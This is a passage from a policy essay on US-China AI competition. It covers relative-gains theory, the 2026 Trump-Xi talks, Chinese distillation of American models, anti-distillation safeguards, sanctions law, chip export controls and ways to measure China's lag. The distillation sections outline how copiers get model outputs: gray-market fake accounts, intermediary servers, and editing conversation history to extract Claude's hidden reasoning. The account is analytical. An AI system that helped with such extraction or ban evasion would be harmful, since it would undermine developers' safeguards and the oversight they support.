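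In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, Snidal (1991) showed that concern about relative gains obstructs cooperation between two countries but matters much less when there are more. Grieco's formula can include this effect if W is an average over several rivals. If China gets 70% of the weight and the other countries each gain 1 unit, W falls from 5 to 3.8, and replication remains welcome until k reaches 3.75.

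Whether AI has two serious competitors or many is disputed. Anthropic considers China the only country besides the United States with well-funded, highly talented developers trying to build the best models, which would make China's relative gains nearly the only ones that matter to the United States. But many more countries compete to use AI well. Snidal allowed that relative gains could still influence who cooperates with whom when a few states dominate. In a later exchange with Powell and Snidal, *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, Grieco accused Snidal of choosing assumptions that avoided the realist argument, and said Powell had left out other reasons to care about relative gains. For example, a country might fear that a rival will become more hostile later, even if war looks unlikely now.

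### Objections to the race

More broadly, Ding objects that Anthropic offers only two futures. He compares its confidence to religious dogma and points out that in January 2025 its chief executive warned of transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, a date that has since moved to 2028. He also doubts that Chinese success would spread authoritarian rule. Many Americans once expected the internet to bring democracy to China, Russia and Iran, and he thinks the opposite prediction about AI repeats the mistake of assuming that a technology determines a country's politics. He also doesn't see two separate national systems competing. For example, Perplexity, an American AI search company, lets its subscribers use Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

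A reader commented under Ding's essay that Ding had not taken seriously the possibility that AI would help build better AI and so improve very quickly. This is the weakest part of Ding's case, and it has become weaker since he wrote the essay because models now do more of the work of AI research. But faster progress in models doesn't prove that armies and industries will adopt them faster. Ding's evidence on adoption comes from more than ten earlier technologies, while Anthropic's comes mostly from Ukraine.

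Others accept that the two countries are competing but doubt there will be one winner. Hao Chen, the Harvard researcher, told the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia that the United States and China are fighting "multiple wars at once" and that language models are only one of them. His example is humanoid factory robots, which need models that can judge distance and predict movement, as well as reliable motors and hands. A country could lead in language models and still lose that market. Miquel Vila, a political risk consultant writing in UnHerd (2026), expects the world economy to divide into regions that rely on different chips, clouds and models. American companies could then be shut out of many countries even if they remained ahead.

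### What China says it wants

Chinese officials mostly describe their aim as preventing American control. Chen and Li report that when the Commerce Ministry rejected the distillation charges in September, its spokesperson accused Washington of technological hegemony and of pursuing a monopoly over computing power. The Fudan University scholars write that China and other countries of the Global South are trying to build "more self-reliant AI ecosystems" and that AI should not become the private property of a few leaders. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), published in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, criticizes Anthropic for recommending tougher measures rather than dialogue. We can't infer from these statements what Beijing would do with a lead, because a country in second place has obvious reasons to prefer sharing to leadership.

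China's plans are better evidence, and they support both views. In 2017, the State Council, China's cabinet, set a goal of making the country the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. More recent policies concentrate on use. Chen says the State Council's "AI+" policy of August 2025 and a manufacturing document that eight ministries issued that December set targets for individual production processes in industries such as shipbuilding, steel and textiles. He regards diffusion as the "end game", but he also calls breakthroughs in frontier models arguably the most important influence on everything that follows. A government that wanted diffusion would therefore still have reason to pursue those breakthroughs.

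Anthropic cites the tens of billions of dollars Beijing has put into AI and semiconductors as evidence that it is highly motivated to lead. That spending would help China either reach a decisive capability first or use AI widely, because a country needs chips both to train models and to run them. How China divides its scarce advanced chips would be better evidence of which goal it has. It would concentrate them on one or two enormous training runs if it were racing for that capability, but spread them among data centers that serve factories and offices if it were mainly interested in use. The public evidence shows a general ambition to lead in AI, but no plan to beat the United States to a decisive capability.

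American pressure may also have changed what China wants. According to Chen, the export controls convinced Chinese companies that either they had lost or they had to build their own chips and software. A country can make the same investments to stop depending on a rival as it would to defeat it, so each government can easily misread the other.

### The talks of September and November 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Washington in late September and again in Shenzhen on November 19. At the first meeting, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control while Trump resisted new restrictions, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Reports of the result differ. CBS News' headline, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), presents the channel as settled. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports only that the two sides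 would continue their dialogue and discuss a way to notify each other of AI incidents. It also quotes the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, as saying there were "no specific new AI developments".

The November meeting produced a little more. Although Washington had just tightened its chip restrictions, the leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They still disagreed about global rules, which Trump rejected (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The next day, Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this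 would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

*Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Bessent, who has repeatedly said the United States must beat China in AI, insisted that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition. Grieco's formula shows how he could believe both. A war that a machine started by mistake would be a disaster for both countries. If preventing it benefits them equally, W − V is zero, and the agreement is worth having no matter how much weight they give to relative gains. A limit on AI development would be much harder to agree on, because the two countries might not benefit equally.

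## What sanctions, access controls and chip controls would change

The United States can make copying harder without China's agreement. American developers can protect their models better, and the government can punish companies that distill them or restrict those companies' access to training chips. The results would also help show how much copying matters. If Chinese developers lost access to Claude and kept up anyway, distillation would be less important than the security agencies say.

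### Making American models harder to distill

The leading American developers don't sell to users in China, but a large gray market does. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes sellers who supply foreign phone numbers, payment systems and fake identity documents, or recruit people in low-income countries to pass identity checks in person. Chinese students, programmers and hobbyists can then reach Claude through intermediary servers, sometimes for 70% to 90% less than the official price. Some intermediaries keep prices low by selling records of their customers' conversations to model developers. Even if Anthropic closed every account that Moonshot controlled, Moonshot could still buy Claude's answers from these intermediaries.

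Limiting what any customer can extract seems to work better than checking who the customer is. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that new methods have cut the amount of data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. Last summer, Moonshot could gather a million answers in about four days. That would take about 40 days after a 90% cut and more than a year after a 99% cut. Anthropic calls this evidence early and can count only the distillers it recognizes.

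Anthropic's new methods mainly protect Claude's reasoning. According to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (2026), customers with new API accounts can no longer edit conversation history, which distillers had done to extract the hidden reasoning. Separate software blocks attempts to extract it. In Anthropic's test, a student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, while one trained on summaries of it scored 71.8%. We would also need the student's score before training to know how much distillation itself added.

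Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue by refusing distillers' traffic, which ran to trillions of tokens. Even ten trillion tokens at $10 per million would bring in $100 million, less than 1% of its third-quarter revenue. Some legitimate customers also have to rewrite their software, and Anthropic now charges for requests that its safeguards block. The company says its false alarm rate is below 0.1%, so a customer that sends 100,000 ordinary requests a day could pay for up to 100 that get no answer.

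Distillers can also switch to another developer's models. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes Reuters reporting that Moonshot has begun distilling Google's and Meta's models because OpenAI's and Anthropic's became harder to copy. A person familiar with Moonshot said the safeguards had slowed its work but that Google's and Meta's models were attractive substitutes. The effect of one company's defenses therefore can't show how much Chinese developers would lose if they couldn't distill any American model.

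American companies would have to close the gaps in their access controls together, by telling one another about fake accounts and new tricks. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* reports that as of April they shared little, because they were unsure what antitrust law allows competitors to exchange. It recommends that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issue a statement like the one that cleared the sharing of cybersecurity information in 2014, and that Congress follow with a legal exemption. This would be one of the easiest measures available, since companies can share the signs of a fraudulent account without discussing prices or products.

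### Why distillation is hard to prosecute as theft

American officials often call distillation theft, but intellectual property law doesn't cover it well, as *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) explains. Copyright could protect a model's code, but a distiller never sees the code. It doesn't protect the model's answers, because an AI system can't be an author. As for patents, training on Claude's answers doesn't by itself use any method that Anthropic has patented.

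Trade secret law comes closer. It protects information that is valuable because others don't know it, provided the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Anyone with an account can get ordinary answers from Claude, so those answers are hardly secret. In *Compulife v. Newman*, a federal appeals court allowed a trade secret claim against a company that had collected huge numbers of insurance quotes from a public website, but that case involved a proprietary database and alleged copying of code.

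*AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that a model's abilities, extracted through millions of answers, might count as a trade secret even if no single answer does, though it acknowledges that this would be a new interpretation. This matters because the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act requires the president to impose at least five of 12 listed sanctions on foreigners who knowingly commit or benefit from significant trade secret theft that threatens national security or economic stability.

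Later events have strengthened the reply. Sokhansanj wrote in July that the case would be different if distillers could obtain a model's full hidden reasoning, but that there was no evidence of this. In September, Anthropic reported that several Chinese companies had done so. Anthropic hides this text from customers and spends money to protect it, so it looks much more like a trade secret than an ordinary answer. The law treats misrepresentation as an improper way to acquire a secret, but allows people to reverse-engineer a product they obtained honestly. A claim limited to hidden reasoning taken through false accounts therefore seems plausible, though no court has tested it.

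The false accounts may also break the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Breaking a website's terms of service does not generally violate the act by itself. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled for a police officer who had taken money to search a license plate database, because his job gave him access to it. By the same reasoning, a customer who opens an account honestly and trains a rival model on the answers probably breaks a contract but not this law.

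Evading a ban by returning to Anthropic under a false name is much closer to hacking than reading a model's answers is. Sokhansanj compares it to *United States v. Cuomo*, in which an appeals court upheld convictions of people who had entered others' credentials on a state website to reach protected records. The comparison is imperfect, because Anthropic itself issues the accounts that distillers open under false names.

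Winning the legal argument might change little in practice. Maldonado points out in *The United States Needs a Strategic Response to Adversarial AI Distillation* that American prosecutors can rarely reach suspects in China. She adds that a company suing over trade secrets would struggle to prove which of a rival's abilities came from its own model's answers. But acquiring a secret by deception can itself be unlawful, so that proof may matter more for damages than for liability. A ruling against the use of false accounts could let the government punish fraud without giving American developers ownership of everything their models write.

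### Sanctions on named companies

In a memorandum of April 23, the White House promised to share information about distillation campaigns, help companies coordinate, develop best practices and "explore a range of measures" to hold those responsible to account (Uren, 2026, *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*). Uren thought these promises looked too much like the weak American response to 20 years of Chinese intellectual property theft.

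The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) would go further. Representatives Huizenga and Moolenaar introduced it on April 15 to stop foreign adversaries from "extracting key technical features" of closed American models, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously a week later. The government would have 180 days to identify the companies responsible and their suppliers of fraudulent accounts. It would then publish their names and decide whether to add them to the Entity List. The president could also freeze their property and block transactions with them, but would not have to. Just Security considers this discretion useful because the threat of sanctions gives a company a reason to stop only if the government can still withhold them. In the spring, it said supporters might attach the act to the annual defense bill.

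Fedasiuk reports that in July, Treasury Secretary Bessent threatened sanctions and said the government was finding traces of American models in many Chinese ones. But by mid-October, the government had not put any company on the Entity List over distillation. In June it had planned to add more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, but it dropped the plan to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, according to a Reuters report that Uren cites. Zhou notes that David Sacks, a prominent Trump adviser on AI, has suggested that companies' own defenses may make government action less urgent.

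Z.ai's record suggests that putting a company on the Entity List may accomplish little. Z.ai has been listed since January 2025 but has still released GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, both among the best open models of their time, and Anthropic says it has also distilled Claude. It might have done even better without the listing.

Blocking sanctions would do more damage because they would also cut off payments, hosting and licensing. Alibaba, whose shares trade in New York, has far more to lose from them than Moonshot. But the sanctions would also hurt American companies. Cloud companies would have to screen their customers, and a company like Cursor might not know whether it could keep using the Chinese weights it had already downloaded. China has also promised countermeasures. Sokhansanj thinks sanctions work better as punishment than as a way to stop distillation.

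The most useful part of the bill for judging the threat may be the investigation it requires. Just Security concedes that the public record doesn't show how central distillation is to any one Chinese company. The government would have to document the methods and their consequences for the economy and national security, then report to Congress, with annual updates for three years. CBO's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) puts the cost of carrying out the bill at $35 million through 2031. That is cheap if the reports include evidence outsiders can check, which the September advisory lacked.

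### Chips in overseas data centers

Until recently, Chinese developers could use advanced Nvidia chips without importing them by renting computing power abroad. The rule that took effect on November 19 restricts these rentals. Data centers now need a license to use advanced chips if they provide "significant" computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters also need licenses to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, though many American-owned buyers there are exempt. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, says the rule stops companies from using remote access to get around limits on physical shipments.

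The rule came four months after the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and using GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", as Stan (2026) reports in *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*. The GB300 belongs to the Blackwell line, which the United States does not allow Nvidia to sell to Chinese companies. In May, BIS (2026) had confirmed that exporters need a license to supply advanced chips to a Chinese company's overseas units. If Moonshot obtained servers without a license, somebody probably broke the rules. If it only rented time on another company's servers, it may have used the gap that the November rule was meant to close.

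Moonshot depends heavily on rented chips. It releases a major model about every six months, and people familiar with the company told Reuters that it expects this interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. That would delay its next flagship, Kimi K4, to around mid-2027. It could also leave Kimi much further behind the American frontier. If Kimi is three months behind at each major release and the frontier advances steadily, its lag grows to nine months and averages six when releases are six months apart, but grows to 15 months and averages nine when they are a year apart. Smaller updates would fill some of the gap between releases, as K3.1 Pro did three months after K3. Moonshot is also looking for capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers, so it may not lose all its computing power.

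American chip companies lose sales under such rules, but Americans who rent chips may gain. The Business Times reports that Asian data centers have started approaching American clients to replace Chinese ones, and that the price of renting Nvidia's B300 fell 7% from the end of October, to $7.19 an hour. Other changes in supply and demand may explain the fall.

U.S. policy on chips has been inconsistent. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened controls by replacing a presumption against selling Nvidia's older H200 to China with case-by-case review. Congressional leaders now want to write tighter controls into law through the annual defense bill.

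### Model access compared with chips

Losing access to Claude deprives a company of one source of training data, while losing access to chips slows all of its development work, including pretraining, experiments and the student model's own attempts during reinforcement learning, and leaves it less capacity to serve customers. Distillation at scale takes substantial computing power, as IAPS points out, so chip controls restrict it too. In a later memo, IAPS urged the White House to link its policy on distillation to chip access.

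Uren calls chip controls the most effective tool the government has. As evidence, he says DeepSeek's V4 came out late because the company tried to train it on Huawei's chips, failed and went back to Nvidia's. But the Harvard researcher Hao Chen says DeepSeek didn't train V4 on Nvidia hardware. If Uren is right, the delay shows how hard it was to replace Nvidia's chips, but if Chen is right, DeepSeek managed to replace them, which would weaken the case for controls.

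Access controls have other advantages. American companies can introduce them within days and withdraw them just as fast if they block too many customers. Chip controls take longer to work because Chinese companies keep the chips they already have. Chip controls also encourage China to build its own chips. Z.ai, for example, has partly switched on a data center that uses Chinese chips. Washington can cut off access to rented Nvidia chips in Malaysia, but it has much less power over Chinese chips in China.

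Over the next year or two, chip controls would probably slow Chinese developers more than losing access to an American model would, because replacing chips is harder than finding another model to distill. But such a slowdown would only confirm that they need computing power, without showing how much they had gained from distillation.

### Bans and American alternatives

The bans closest to becoming law apply to the government. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced in the House on October 1, would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software built on them. Section 1651 of the Senate's defense bill would bar the Pentagon from using models from ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Zhou reports that neither had become law by mid-October. Such rules protect sensitive systems from hidden flaws with little disruption, because most American users could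 keep the models they have.

The Senate text also covers models "substantially derived" from a restricted one, including through distillation. Nvidia's Nemotron models were trained in large part using Chinese open models, so this definition could keep the Pentagon from using an American company's model even if it worked well and contained no Chinese code. In Interconnects, Lambert expects that no bill will ban open models outright, but warns that legal uncertainty and paperwork could still drive out small developers.

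A ban on all American use of Chinese models would show how much Americans depend on them, but it would be an expensive test. If startups moved to American models within weeks and their costs barely rose, they would have gained little from the Chinese ones. If many of them closed, as their founders predict, the gain would have been large.

Better American open models would give users an alternative to Chinese ones without forcing anyone to switch. Private companies are already paying for some. In October, the startup Reflection AI released Beam, which has 501 billion parameters and uses 23 billion at a time. Zhou reports that Nvidia has invested about $800 million in the company and was discussing a larger role. If American users switched to Beam or Amazon's Ergo once these were good enough, they would keep most of the savings and depend less on Beijing, but this would not reduce misuse.

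### The argument for letting them copy

Kevin Xu of Interconnected Capital thinks that stopping distillation could help China in the long run. As Lambert presents Xu's argument in Interconnects, Chinese companies will never learn the techniques they need to take the lead if they are "addicted to distillation". Cutting them off would lengthen the American lead for a while but force them to learn those techniques. Lambert notes that people have the same debate about advanced chips.

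The history of the Soviet computer industry seems to support Xu. In 1964 IBM announced System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that could all run the same programs. The Soviet Union had some strong designs, including Sergei Lebedev's BESM-6, but its many machines could not share software. At the end of the 1960s, the government decided to build a new family compatible with IBM's, over the objections of Lebedev and others. This gave Soviet users access to a huge stock of existing programs. But the first machines appeared only in the early 1970s, when IBM was already delivering the successor to System/360. Soviet engineers then had to copy that too, and they never caught up.

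Copying may not be why Soviet computing stayed behind, however. The Soviet Union was already behind when it decided to copy, and that was partly why it did. Its factories produced unreliable components, Western export controls kept out better ones, and manufacturers had little reason to listen to customers. Soviet engineers also kept designing original computers, such as the Elbrus series, and those didn't overtake the West either. If copying had been the main problem, the original machines should have done much better.

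Japanese companies copied the same American computers but went on to improve on them. Fujitsu and Hitachi built machines that ran IBM's software, and Fujitsu invested in a company founded by Gene Amdahl, a chief designer of System/360. In 1975 that company delivered a computer, developed with Fujitsu's help, that was faster and cheaper than IBM's best comparable model. By 1979 Fujitsu was selling more computers in Japan than IBM. Hitachi also tried to buy stolen IBM secrets and pleaded guilty in an American court in 1983. Both companies learned from copying because they had to compete for customers and could make excellent chips.

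Chinese AI developers look more like Fujitsu than like the Soviet ministries. They compete fiercely with one another, publish their research and design original architectures while they distill. Their weakness in chips is closer to the Soviet case. The first reported response to tighter access also only partly supports Xu's argument. Moonshot looked for new American models to distill, which suggests a habit of dependence. But it also means the restrictions so far haven't pushed the company to develop the independent skills Xu expects.

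Suppose Xu is right about the mechanism, and a Chinese company that distills stays four months behind American developers. If it loses access, it falls seven months behind but learns enough to close the gap by a month each year. It would be four months behind again after three years and level after seven. If the most important AI capabilities arrive within three years, as Anthropic expects, the United States should cut off its access now. If the competition lasts for decades, as Jeffrey Ding's theory implies, letting it keep distilling might be wiser. Even then, American developers would face a closer competitor in the meantime, and criminals would get capable models three months sooner.

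### Which changes in the lag would be informative

The delay of Z.ai's GLM-5.5 doesn't show whether distillation or chips matter more. The source who partly blamed better safeguards also expected the new chip rule to add to the delay, possibly pushing the release into 2027. The two restrictions took effect within months of each other, so timing can't separate their effects. Comparing companies could, because some depend more on distilling American models and others on rented chips. ByteDance was not accused in the September advisory, and an academic test found few signs of distillation in its models, so it is a useful comparison.

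| What happens to the lag during 2027 | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| It grows for the accused companies, even those with enough chips, but not for ByteDance | Distillation was decisive |
| It grows for companies that rent chips abroad, including any that don't distill, but not for those with enough chips of their own | Chips were decisive |
| It grows for a few months, then shrinks as companies find other teachers or hire experts | Distillation saved time but was replaceable |
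| It stays the same for everyone, although the restrictions clearly held | Chinese developers needed neither as much as Washington thought |
| It stays the same because companies got around the restrictions | Nothing about how much either one mattered |

The change in the lag would have to be large and last through at least two major releases. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, so a swing of two or three months could easily be chance. A lag that grew mainly on coding and agent tasks would be stronger evidence about distillation than one that grew equally on all tasks, because Chinese companies sought Claude's answers mostly for coding and agent work.

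The lag can also grow because American companies speed up, or shrink because they hold back their best models, even if Chinese developers' rate of progress hasn't changed. Researchers should therefore also measure how quickly each Chinese company's models improve on a fixed set of unpublished tests. If Moonshot's models had been gaining 14 points a year and slowed to seven after the company lost access to American models but kept its chips, the loss of distillation would be the likely reason.
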